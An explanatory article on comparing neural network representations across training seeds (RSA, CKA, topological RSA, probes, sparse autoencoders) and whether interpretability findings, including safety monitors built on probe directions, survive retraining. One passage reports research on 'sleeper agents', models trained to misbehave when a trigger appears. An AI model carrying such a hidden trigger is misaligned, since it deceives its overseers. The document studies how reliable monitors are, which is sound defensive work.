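# Topological comparison of neural networks across training seeds, and what it shows about the reproducibility of interpretability findings

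## What it means for two training runs to share a concept

A neural network learns by adjusting numerical weights until its outputs fit its training data. Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes both. Two runs that differ only in their seed usually end up about equally accurate, but they can differ a good deal internally. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, mostly examine a single run, so it is unclear how many of their findings would recur in a second. Topological comparison is one way to find out, by checking whether inputs that lie close together inside one network also lie close together inside the other.

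Whether two training runs share a concept matters for safety work. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model's internal activity along which harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. A monitor based on that direction could flag dangerous requests as they come in. If the developer then retrains the model, the researcher needs to know whether the new model still has that direction.

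Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested an easier version of this, in which the new model is made by further training the old one. Tsatsos fitted a detector to each of four base models, using 450 prompts, and applied it unchanged to two successors of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°, but the detectors' performance barely changed. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt outscores a random safe one, changed by between -0.011 and +0.027.

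That is encouraging, but a successor starts from its base model's weights, while a network retrained from a fresh seed starts from new random ones. It is also unclear how well the detectors tracked harm before transfer. On a second benchmark, they flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that merely sound harmful. After transfer to the successors made by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), they flagged 38% to 68%, so part of what transferred was a response to alarming words.

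### Layers, features, probes and dictionaries

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, one per unit. This list, the activation vector, is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units (4,096 in the Llama-3.1-8B model that Tsatsos used). The points for a fixed list of inputs form the layer representation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts. A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, in a layer's activations that tracks one concept. Individual neurons seldom track a single concept, since many respond to several unrelated ones.

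One of the two common ways to find features is to train a linear probe on labelled examples. The probe is a linear classifier that takes the activation vector *x* and computes a score *w·x + b*. Training chooses the weights *w* and the offset *b* so that, say, harmful requests score above zero. Only changes in *x* along *w* affect the score. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the network uses it. Later layers may ignore it, or the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the label.

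A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller-purpose network whose training task is to rewrite each activation vector *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, *h ≈ Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* lists their strengths, nearly all zero. The standard version minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength in use, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then look at the inputs that drive a direction hardest and give it a name, such as "requests for weapons".

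### Three places where a seed enters

When someone reports that a finding "holds across seeds", the phrase can refer to three quite different experiments.

The most demanding comparison changes the seed of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine new pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed set the initial weights and also how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but the runs agreed only moderately on their answers to multiple-choice questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) similarly found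 that the next-word predictions of smaller models drift apart during training and never come back together. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two runs behave alike, and even weaker evidence that their internals match. If a feature does recur across pretraining seeds, though, it can be attributed to the training recipe as a whole, because no run has inherited anything from another.

Changing only the fine-tuning seed takes far less compute than repeating pretraining, because every run starts from the same pretrained base. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model several times and recorded which SAE features were active together in two of its layers, keeping the 10,000 strongest pairs. On a scale where 0 means identical lists of pairs and 1 means no overlap, the fine-tuned runs were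 0.057 to 0.061 from the base, and runs that differed only in seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. More than half the apparent effect of fine-tuning was therefore the distance expected between reruns.

An experiment like this can establish that a fine-tuning recipe reliably produces some change in that particular base model. It can't establish that the base's own features would come back if someone pretrained it again, since all the runs inherit them from the same base. The distinction matters for safety monitors. Tsatsos cites work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Directions that exposed the misbehaviour carried over between sleeper agents with the same base model, but not between those with different bases.

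The third seed belongs to the analysis tool. A researcher can freeze one network, save its activations, and train two SAEs on them from different seeds, so that any disagreement comes from the tool. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many individual SAE features fail to reappear, although groups of them span subspaces that do. Agreement only suggests that a result is correct. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) treats agreement as a desirable property of a method but ranks faithfulness to the network's actual mechanisms above it. That ranking seems right, since a tool could return the same wrong answer every time. A stable SAE also gives no information about a second network.

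### Comparing layers through distances

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer in one pretraining run corresponds to a layer in another. Comparing the layers unit by unit won't work, because unit 7 in one run need not do the same job as unit 7 in the other. Neuroscientists faced the same problem when comparing brains, and they addressed it with representational similarity analysis (RSA). Schütt's *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes three steps. The researcher first measures the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs and records the distances in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The next step is to compare two RDMs, for instance by correlating their entries. The last is to rank the candidate matches by how well their RDMs fit.

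A small invented example shows the mechanics. Take four requests: how to kill a person, how to steal a car, how to kill a Python process (a running computer program) and how to steal the show. Let run A have a layer with two units. Unit 1 gives 0 for "kill" and 5 for "steal", while unit 2 gives 12 for the harmful requests and 0 for the harmless ones. The four points are then (0, 12), (5, 12), (0, 0) and (5, 0), and the RDM is:

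| Run A | Kill a person | Steal a car | Kill a process | Steal the show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kill a person** | 0 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| **Steal a car** | 5 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| **Kill a process** | 12 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| **Steal the show** | 13 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

The table is symmetric, so it holds six distinct distances. The researcher feeds the same four requests to a second run, computes the six distances there, and correlates the two lists. The researcher repeats this for each layer of the second run and takes the layer with the highest correlation as the best match for the first run's layer.

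Let run B be run A with its two units swapped. Its points are (12, 0), (12, 5), (0, 0) and (0, 5), and its RDM is identical to run A's. Let run C be run A rotated by about 53°, which puts the points at (-9.6, 7.2), (-6.6, 11.2), (0, 0) and (3, 4). Neither unit now tracks a nameable feature. But the first two points, which differ by 3 on one unit and 4 on the other, are still 5 apart, and the other five distances are also unchanged.

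This holds in general. Rotations, reflections and reorderings of units are all multiplications by an orthogonal matrix *Q*, meaning one for which *QᵀQ* is the identity, and for any two points *x* and *y*

‖*Qx* − *Qy*‖² = (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*QᵀQ*(*x* − *y*) = ‖*x* − *y*‖².

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity score should ignore these changes, but not every invertible linear map, since such maps can also stretch some directions and shrink others. A score that ignored all invertible linear maps would give the same value for any layer with at least as many units as there are inputs, provided the activations have full rank, so it couldn't tell those layers apart.

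The changes of coordinates that preserve a network's computation differ between its parts. In layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, reordering the units is harmless, but a general rotation would change the computation. A transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which its layers add, has no such operation, and Barez and colleagues explain that features there may lie in any direction. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) compares two 12-layer language models trained from different seeds. After the models were aligned by the directions that produce their outputs, their intermediate concepts lay in frames about 90° apart, as one would expect of unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space.

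So even when two runs have identical RDMs, a detector built on one may fail on the other. The rule "flag the request if unit 2 exceeds 6" works in run A. In run B unit 2 gives 0, 5, 0 and 5, so the rule flags nothing, and a lower threshold would only separate stealing from killing. The rule still happens to work in run C, because the gap between harmful and harmless is wide enough that the rotation doesn't close it. Something similar may explain the results for the successors that Tsatsos tested. If the two classes formed equal round clouds, a probe would keep a share of their separation equal to the cosine of the angle, about 87% at 30°. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98%.

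Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the other score that recurs in this literature. It works from similarities between inputs where RSA usually works from distances. Let *X* and *Y* hold the activations of two layers for the same inputs, one row per input, with each column shifted to average zero. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖*YᵀX*‖² / (‖*XᵀX*‖ ‖*YᵀY*‖),

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one layer are similar in the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Rotating a layer or rescaling all of it leaves the score alone, so runs A, B and C would score exactly 1 against each other. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could pair up corresponding layers of networks trained from different initial weights where earlier scores failed.

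### Geometry and topology

An RDM describes the geometry of a layer, meaning how far apart any two inputs are. Its topology, in the loose sense used here, is which inputs are neighbours. In a hypothetical run D, unit 2 gives 40 for harmful requests instead of 12, which more than triples every distance between a harmful and a harmless request. If "neighbour" means "closer than 8", each run has the same two neighbouring pairs, so the topology hasn't changed.

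Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, give a reason to expect neighbour relations to be more repeatable across seeds than large distances. They compare a representation to a storage room, where putting related things together is a tighter constraint than keeping unrelated things apart, because only one direction leads towards a given spot and many lead away from it. Once two inputs are far enough apart to distinguish perfectly, moving them further apart has little benefit. Large distances might therefore vary from seed to seed without affecting what the network computes.

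This is a hypothesis, and the same paper acknowledges that discarding distances could also discard the information that distinguishes one layer from the next. It proposes a compromise, topological RSA (tRSA), which ignores differences among very small distances and among very large ones but keeps differences among intermediate distances.

### Four things "the same" can mean

Everything so far concerns whole layers, but the researcher with the monitor cares about one direction. Several different claims fall between these two levels, and using the word "same" for all of them tends to blur the differences.

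In the weakest sense, two training runs share a concept when their layers match, meaning that the distances, similarities or neighbours among some set of inputs agree across the runs. RSA and CKA both test this, but each gives one number for the whole layer. Kornblith and colleagues note that Euclidean distances depend mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, so a concept that moves the activations only a little will hardly affect that number.

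A more specific claim is that a subspace matches, meaning that some small set of directions in run A spans the same plane, or higher-dimensional equivalent, as a set in run B. Since the two runs may be rotated relative to each other, the researcher must first align them, commonly with a Procrustes rotation. This is the orthogonal matrix *R* that minimizes ‖*XR* − *Y*‖, and it is computed from the singular value decomposition *XᵀY* = *UΣVᵀ* as *R* = *UVᵀ*. For runs A and B, this matrix would recover the swap of units.

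A stronger claim is that a single feature matches, meaning that a particular direction in run A has a particular counterpart in run B. A shared subspace doesn't guarantee this. Two runs might represent dangerous requests in the same plane, but an SAE might divide that plane into "violence" and "theft" in one run and into "harm in general" and "violence rather than theft" in the other.

The claim that matters most for a safety intervention is that the feature has the same causal effect. Testing it means changing the activations and watching the behaviour. One standard method removes the component of an activation *h* along the feature's direction *w*, replacing *h* with

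*h* − (*h·w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

and checks whether the model, say, stops refusing harmful requests. If both runs change in the same way, they share more than a decodable signal. If neither changes, the result is harder to read, because Barez and colleagues point out that a network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. Tsatsos ran no test of this kind, so those results support reusing a detector and leave open whether the direction does anything in the model.

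These claims get more specific, but they don't form a strict hierarchy. Two runs could produce the same behaviour through very different features. This is roughly what Barez and colleagues call weak universality, in which the same algorithm recurs with different representations. They consider the evidence for this better than the evidence for strong universality, in which the representations also converge.

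*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes other ways in which two mechanisms may correspond: in function, position, timing of development, connections to other parts, or geometric configuration. Trott then tracked very simple attention heads, which attend to the previous token, across different seeds of four small language models. These heads appeared at nearly the same point in training every time, around step 1,000, but their layer was much less consistent. In the smallest model, it was sometimes the third and sometimes the fourth. *Position* (2026), a paper urging more study of training dynamics, cites a similar result for the heads that matter most for distinguishing word senses, whose layers vary with the seed.

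A single matching pair of runs proves little, whichever sense of "share" one picks. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) define reliable agreement as the probability that two independent runs meet a fixed criterion. That seems the right way to read "reproducible", and estimating this probability takes more than two runs.

### What the seeds leave fixed

Suppose the harmful-request direction appears in all ten pretraining runs, with the same causal effect. The runs share their training data and objective (the score that training tries to improve) as well as their architecture, so the result doesn't show that networks with this architecture would form the direction under other conditions. Shi and colleagues group data distribution, sample size, model class, objective and training procedure into one "learning condition", and recurrence across seeds is evidence about that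 combination rather than any one part of it.

Training data substantially affect the representations a network learns. When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on different image datasets, they found similar representations in the early layers but not in the later ones. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) argues that the training objective is also important, while citing other work that gives architecture and dataset a central role. To attribute a shared direction to the architecture, one would have to keep the architecture fixed, vary the data and the objective, and still find the direction. Ideally, one would also train other architectures on the original data and check that the direction is absent.

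How much of this the researcher needs depends on how the developer retrains the model. If the developer reruns the same recipe on the same data, recurrence across seeds is the relevant evidence. But developers usually train the next model on a new mix of data, often with a changed architecture, and then even perfect recurrence across seeds is only a starting point. Trott chose seeds of one architecture as a starting point because if a finding can't generalise across them, it is hard to see where it could.

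## Image classifiers that differ only in their starting weights

The simplest way to test whether a network's internals recur is to retrain it with new starting weights and change nothing else. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) did this with image classifiers in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*. Their reason was that neuroscientists often use a single trained network as a model of the visual brain, and how well it fits could depend partly on the seed.

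Their main network, All-CNN-C, has nine convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across the output of the layer before it. They trained it ten times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and did the same with a seven-layer design, All-CNN-7. Every run used the same images in the same order, so the seed determined only the starting weights. Accuracy varied little within each design, from 84.4% to 85.9% for All-CNN-C and from 77.6% to 78.95% for All-CNN-7.

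They then fed every run the same 1,000 test images, 100 from each category, and computed an RDM for each layer. The distance between two images was one minus the correlation between their activation vectors, and 1,000 images give 499,500 such distances. For a given layer, the "representational consistency" of runs A and B is the squared correlation between their two lists of distances:

consistency = *r*(RDM_A, RDM_B)²

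Consistency is the squared correlation between two runs' distances, or the share of the variance in one run's distances that the other's account for. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and the figures below are averages over those pairs. Because they are squared, they look lower than the plain correlations that other papers report. For example, a consistency of 44% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66.

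The runs were nearly identical in the first layer, but consistency fell with depth, to 44% in All-CNN-C and 71% in All-CNN-7. Mehrer and colleagues repeated the experiment with AlexNet, a larger network, on the much bigger ImageNet collection. Consistency was lowest in the first fully connected layer (fc6), at 62%, and rose back to 84% in the penultimate layer. The amount of disagreement therefore depends substantially on the architecture, and the deepest layer isn't always the least consistent.

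For comparison, they also split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves with the same ten categories, and compared runs that had the same starting weights but trained on different halves. The consistency of the representations dropped about as much as it did between runs that differed only in their seed.

The exact percentages depend on the distance used. With Euclidean distance, consistency in the final layer of All-CNN-C was 74% instead of 44%, partly because Euclidean distance also reflects how strongly an image activates the layer overall. Consistency declined with depth under every distance tested.

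### Category centres agree better than individual images

The training objective rewards a classifier for keeping the categories apart but barely constrains where a particular photograph of a cat should sit among the other cats. Mehrer and colleagues therefore suspected that the arrangement of categories is similar across runs, while the arrangement of images within each category varies.

To check, they averaged the activation vectors of each category's 100 images to get ten category centres, then compared the distances between centres across runs. In the final layer of All-CNN-C, the consistency of the centres was 0.88, compared with 0.44 for individual images. When they put the images into ten random groups instead, the consistency of the group centres was mostly between 0.14 and 0.81, which suggests that noise removal through averaging may not be the only reason the category centres agreed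 more.

A little algebra shows how both figures can hold at once. Write the activation vector of image *i* in category *c* as *m_c* + *e_i*, where *m_c* is the category centre and *e_i* is the image's offset from it. For squared Euclidean distance, two images in the same category are

‖*e_i* − *e_j*‖²

apart, which doesn't involve the centre at all. Two images in different categories *c* and *d* are

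‖(*m_c* − *m_d*) + (*e_i* − *e_j*)‖²

apart, which mixes the centres with the offsets. If the offsets change from run to run, both kinds of distance change, even when the centres stay put. Only about 10% of the 499,500 pairs lie within a category, so those pairs are unlikely to explain the low overall figure on their own. The offsets must be disturbing distances between categories too.

This matters for the researcher's harmful-request monitor because the centres that agree so well belong to categories named in the training labels, and pretraining text has no labels for harm. A direction for dangerous requests may therefore be more like the structure inside a category, where runs agree less. This extrapolates from small image classifiers, and predicting text might constrain such a direction in ways that classifying images doesn't.

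### Dropout and training time

If the objective only loosely constrains the images' positions, an extra constraint during training might make them more consistent across runs. Mehrer and colleagues tried dropout, which silences a random share of units at each training step, and trained ten runs at each of nine dropout rates. Consistency in the final layer peaked at 64.7%, when dropout silenced 60% of units. Applying dropout at test time as well, and averaging ten RDMs per run, raised it to 67.8%, which still left about a third of the variance unshared. At a dropout rate of 80%, the consistency of the centres fell from 0.88 to 0.74, and overall consistency dropped again.

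Their explanation is that dropout pulls images closer to their category centres, and since the centres agree between networks, tighter clusters mean more agreement overall. This is plausible, but another of their results seems to conflict with it. Across the layers of the original network, those that clustered the categories most tightly were the *least* consistent (*r* = −0.92). That correlation comes from nine layers of one architecture, and much more than clustering changes with depth, so the dropout experiment seems to be better evidence of how clustering affects consistency.

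They also tracked consistency during training. It was high after the first pass through the data, then declined and settled after about 50 of the 350 passes. Across those passes, consistency and test accuracy had a correlation of −0.91. These results suggest that learning makes the runs different.

Some of the agreement between shallow layers, however, may not come from learning. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that images with similar pixels tend to land close together in the shallow layers of any network, trained or not. They made two copies of a trained network and added random noise to the weights of each. The first layers of the two copies had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. After they subtracted the part of each similarity matrix that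 the raw images predict, the scores were 0.43 for the noisy copies and 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair, the order one would expect. The near-perfect consistency of Mehrer's shallow layers therefore probably overstates how much learned structure the runs share there, and the fall in consistency with depth and training may look steeper than it should.

### Matching single units and matching whole layers

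Five years before Mehrer's experiment, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked the more demanding question of whether each unit in one run has a counterpart in another. In *Convergent Learning*, they trained four AlexNet-style networks from different starting weights, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one run, they found the unit in the same layer of another run whose activations correlated best with its own.

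Many units in one run had no close match in the other. For one pair of runs, the share of units whose best correlation was below 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Some units did have nearly perfect matches, so the runs shared a core set of units, but each also had many of its own.

A unit with no match in another run may still represent a feature that both runs learned. Li and colleagues give the example of one run that covers a subspace of human faces with six units while another covers it with five, which leaves one unit unmatched. To test for this, they predicted each unit in one run from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Reasonable predictions used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that runs share low-dimensional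 subspaces but not the individual directions that span them. The evidence comes mostly from those two layers, because predictions in the three deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

Kornblith and colleagues compared layers rather than individual units. To test a similarity score, they took a layer from one run, used the score to find the most similar layer in another run, and checked whether the two were at the same depth. They used ten runs of a small network modelled on All-CNN-C. With nine candidate layers, guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. Several variants of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the best-correlated combinations of units, were right between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time.

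CKA's advantage was specific to that kind of network. On ten transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, most scores did well. Linear CKA identified the right layer between 74% and 96% of the time, depending on where in the layer the activations came from, and CCA did better at some of those places.

### How a layer can be recognisable and still differ

On two very similar architectures, runs share only 44% of the variance in their final-layer distances, yet CKA almost always matches each layer to its counterpart in another run. Both results can be true because layer matching is a relative test. Layer 8 of run A has to resemble layer 8 of run B more than it resembles B's layers 7 and 9, so a modest resemblance is enough if the others are weaker.

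The comparison excludes the other layers of run A, which would be the closest matches in the deeper part of the network. Mehrer and colleagues found that a deep layer is more similar to the neighbouring layers of its own run than to the same layer of a different run. Lin and Kriegeskorte later used this architecture to test whether tRSA can recognise layers across seeds.

Like Euclidean distances, CKA also depends mainly on whatever varies most, and Kornblith and colleagues show by how much. Linear CKA can be written as

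CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨*uᵢ*, *vⱼ*⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Here the *uᵢ* are the principal patterns of variation across inputs in one layer and the λᵢ are the variances along them. The *vⱼ* and μⱼ are the corresponding patterns and variances for the other layer. If both runs share two patterns, and one has ten times the variance of the other in each run, it counts a hundred times as much.

Suppose two runs share one pattern with variance 10, and each also has ten patterns of its own, each with variance 1. Half of the variance in each run is then private, but CKA is still 0.91, because the numerator is 10 × 10 = 100 and the denominator is 100 + 10 = 110. If the harmful-request direction were one of the ten private patterns in one run, we couldn't tell from the score that the other run lacked it.

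The shared part is also small in real networks. Kornblith and colleagues examined a network with 64 units in its penultimate layer and found that two runs shared a subspace of about ten dimensions in that layer, the same as the number of categories. This fits well with Mehrer's finding that the category centres agree. But runs must also share something about how images are arranged within a category, because when Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately for each category, the scores were similar to those for all images together.

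### The same measurements on transformers

All of this began with image classifiers, most of them tiny by current standards. More recent work has made similar measurements on language models.

The results for single units are similar. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They counted a unit as universal if its best correlation with units in each other run, averaged over those runs, exceeded a baseline by more than 0.5. The baseline was the best correlation after randomly mixing the other run's units. By this standard, 4.2% of units were universal in the small version and 1.2% in the medium one. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar test to the small version at different points in training, and the share rose from 4.7% after 100,000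 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. Subtracting a baseline makes this test stricter than Li's, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with his. The few universal units seem to matter, since switching them off changed the models' predictions far more than switching off units without counterparts.

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, trained GPT-2 Small five times on each of five kinds of text, then used CKA to compare whole layers between runs on 243 English sentences. The table gives the averages for the last eight of the model's twelve blocks.

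| Training text | Mean CKA between seeds |
|---|---|
| Simple English stories | 0.90 |
| Machine code | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly | 0.69 |
| None (untrained) | 0.67 |

In the last row, two networks that had learned nothing scored a CKA of 0.67, so a score of 0.69 is little evidence of agreement. This baseline is rough because it comes from a single pair. The machine-code runs have little room to differ on these sentences, because their activations vary along only about three effective dimensions. Parra also notes that documents were packed differently for one of the five seeds, so the starting weights weren't the only thing that varied.

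Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeat Mehrer's design most closely, in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*. They trained two-layer transformers on a small artificial language, with ten seeds per training objective, and correlated the RDMs of all 45 seed pairs. The mean correlation was 0.71 in both layers for models that predict the next word, and 0.76 and 0.78 for models that judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The squared correlations are roughly 50% to 60%, between the low points of All-CNN-C and AlexNet.

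Yang and colleagues then checked whether a finding based on one run would hold up in the others. Mehrer's team had only warned that such findings might not. The finding was that a model's RDMs match those from brain scans of people learning the same language. The match was statistically significant in all ten runs of the next-word models but in only four of ten runs of the grammar models, even though the grammar models' RDMs agreed with each other slightly better than the next-word models' did.

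Such a result is possible because the match with the brain is weak, and a weak match can depend on the part of the RDM that runs don't share. If run A's RDM has a correlation of 0.77 with run B's and 0.1 with the brain's, run B's correlation with the brain could mathematically be anything from −0.56 to 0.71. In the original analysis of one grammar model, the match was stronger in the second layer than in the first. When Yang and colleagues averaged the RDMs of all ten runs, only the first layer still had a significant match.

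## Topological RSA tested on recognising layers across seeds

The distances between images often differed across Mehrer's runs, especially in the deeper layers. Perhaps most of these differences are in distances that don't affect what the network computes. If so, a comparison that ignores those distances should be better at recognising a layer after the seed has changed. Lin and Kriegeskorte designed tRSA around this idea and tested it on ten runs of the same architecture, All-CNN-C. It recognised layers about as well as ordinary RSA did.

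### Compressing both ends of the range

The method follows the usual RSA procedure but changes the table. It passes each distance *d* between two inputs through a function with a lower threshold *l* and an upper threshold *u*:

- GT(*d*) = 0 if *d* ≤ *l*
- GT(*d*) = (*d* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*) if *l* < *d* < *u*
- GT(*d*) = 1 if *d* ≥ *u*

Pairs closer than *l* count as being in the same place, and pairs further apart than *u* count as different. The exact distance matters only for pairs in between. The table of transformed distances, called the representational geo-topological matrix (RGTM), replaces the RDM in every later step. If *l* is zero and *u* is the largest distance, the function only rescales the distances, so ordinary RSA is a special case of topological RSA.

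Lin and Kriegeskorte give a second reason for the upper threshold, in addition to the storage-room argument from the first section. In a space with many dimensions, a flat boundary can usually divide randomly placed clusters into any two groups. Later layers could therefore read out whatever grouping they need, almost regardless of the clusters' exact positions.

The lower threshold is there because brain recordings are noisy. When two inputs evoke nearly the same response, noise may account for most of the measured distance between them. This reason is much weaker for activations read directly from a network, and the lower threshold could even make a safety monitor worse. A layer might place "how to kill a process" close to "how to kill a person" because the wording is similar, and the transform would then erase the distinction the monitor needs.

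In this invented example, four inputs (P, Q, R and S) have six distances between them, and two runs order these distances slightly differently. The last column uses *l* = 0.25 and *u* = 0.75.

| Pair | Run A | Run B | Either run after the transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| P–Q | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| P–R | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Q–R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P–S | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Q–S | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| R–S | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |

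The runs disagree about which pair is closest and which is furthest apart. The squared differences in rank add up to 8, so the rank correlation between the two lists is

1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77.

After the transform, the lists are identical. This is an improvement if the order of the large distances varies randomly with the seed, because the transform has then removed noise. But if the order reflects something about what the layer does, the transform has removed some of the information that makes the layer recognisable.

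In their experiments, Lin and Kriegeskorte apply the transform to ranks instead of raw distances. They replace each distance with its position in that run's own ordering and set *l* and *u* as quantiles, so that *l* = 0.4 turns the smallest 40% of distances into zeros. This makes two runs comparable even if one has much larger activations. In the example, the six ranks become 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With *u* = 0.75, P–S is below the upper threshold only in run A and Q–S only in run B, so the tables still differ. Lowering *u* to 0.6 makes them agree.

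Ranking also makes the geometric method fairly coarse, because it keeps only the order of the distances. Run D in the first section stretched some of run A's distances without changing their order, so ranking would make those two runs identical. The experiments therefore compare a full ordering of the distances with a compressed ordering, and don't test either against the distances themselves.

### Shortest paths between inputs

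An RGTM treats each pair of inputs separately. Lin and Kriegeskorte also propose the representational geodesic-distance matrix (RGDM), which takes account of the inputs in between. They propose it because a layer's responses to all possible inputs may form a curved surface. A straight line between two responses can then cross a region that contains no responses, much as a straight line between the tips of a horseshoe crosses the gap.

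To build an RGDM, the researcher makes a graph with one node per input and connects two inputs if their distance is below *u*. The length of each connection is the transformed distance between its two inputs. The RGDM entry for a pair of inputs is the length of the shortest route between them, or infinity if there is no route.

In the example, with the raw distances and the original thresholds, P connects to both Q and R with length 0, and Q connects to R with length 0.5. The shortest route from Q to R goes through P and has length 0, so their distance in the RGDM is 0. S has no connections, so it is infinitely far from every other input. If the researcher drops P from the inputs, the distance from Q to R rises to 0.5, although neither network has changed.

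### A figure of eight

Lin and Kriegeskorte use four invented shapes to show that topology can reveal something the RDM misses. Each shape consists of 40 points, which stand for the responses to 40 inputs. One is a flat figure of eight, and another is the same figure bent out of its plane. Both have two holes because their strands cross in the middle. The other two are "untangled" versions of these, which have only one hole because the strands pass very close to each other without touching.

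The two flat shapes have similar RDMs, and so do the two bent ones. Whether the strands cross barely affects the RDM, because untangling them moves only a few points a short distance. The RGTM, with *l* = 0 and *u* = 0.075, keeps little more than which points are close neighbours, so the crossing shows up clearly as a patch of extra neighbours.

The RGDM is even more sensitive, because a crossing creates shortcuts. Suppose the points are evenly spaced and two of them lie on the same lobe, each two steps from the crossing but on different strands. The route through the crossing takes four steps, while in the untangled shape the only route goes around the lobe and takes 16. The crossing also shortens the routes between many other pairs, so a tiny change in the shape affects a large part of the table.

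This shows that the method can detect a difference in topology when there is one, but not that the layers of a trained network differ in this way. The thresholds are also awkward for the wider argument, because *l* and *u* are both so low that the demonstration uses a purely local setting, which was the weak one on real data.

### Ten runs with one held out

The seed experiment tests whether a layer's table is distinctive enough to recognise in a new run. Lin and Kriegeskorte trained All-CNN-C from ten seeds and gave every run the same 62 colour images of faces, objects and places, which makes 1,891 distances per layer. They held out each run in turn and averaged the tables of the other nine, layer by layer. They then matched each layer of the held-out run to the closest average, and counted the match as correct if it was the same layer. Layer-identification accuracy is the share of correct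 matches across all ten runs, and guessing would get roughly one in ten right.

"Closest" here means the smallest Euclidean distance between tables. This amounts to much the same thing as the highest correlation. Two RGTMs built from ranks with the same thresholds contain the same values in different places, so they have the same mean and the same variance σ². For two such lists *a* and *b* of *n* values, with correlation *r*,

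‖*a* − *b*‖² = 2*n*σ²(1 − *r*),

and a smaller distance always means a higher correlation. An average over nine runs has less spread than a single table, so in the test itself the equivalence is only approximate.

Averaging over nine runs also makes the task easier, because it cancels much of what is peculiar to each run. The researcher with the monitor, who has just retrained a model, may have only one old run to compare with the new one.

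Ordinary RSA belongs to the tRSA family, so the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than RSA on the data used to choose it. To compare the methods fairly, Lin and Kriegeskorte divided the possible thresholds into five zones and drew ten random pairs from each.

| Zone | Thresholds | What the table keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry-sensitive | *l* low, *u* high | Most of the ordering of distances |
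| Topology-sensitive | *l* and *u* close together | Little more than whether a pair is near or far |
| Local extractor | Both low | Which pairs are very close neighbours |
| Global extractor | Both high | Which pairs lie at opposite ends of the set |
| Intermediate | Between the others | Some of each |

The researchers resampled runs and images together to test whether differences between zones would generalise to other runs and images. At low noise, the topology-sensitive and geometry-sensitive settings did about equally well, with no significant difference. Local extractors could do significantly worse than geometry-sensitive or intermediate settings.

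So the fine differences at both ends of the range are largely redundant for recognising a layer in this network. This is a weaker claim than the hypothesis that motivated the method, which was that variation among large distances is mostly noise from the random seed. If that were true, removing the variation should have raised accuracy, unless accuracy was already near its maximum. It may have been, since Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA almost always matched layers correctly in a similar network. And with ten runs and 62 images, the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that the two kinds of table are equally good.

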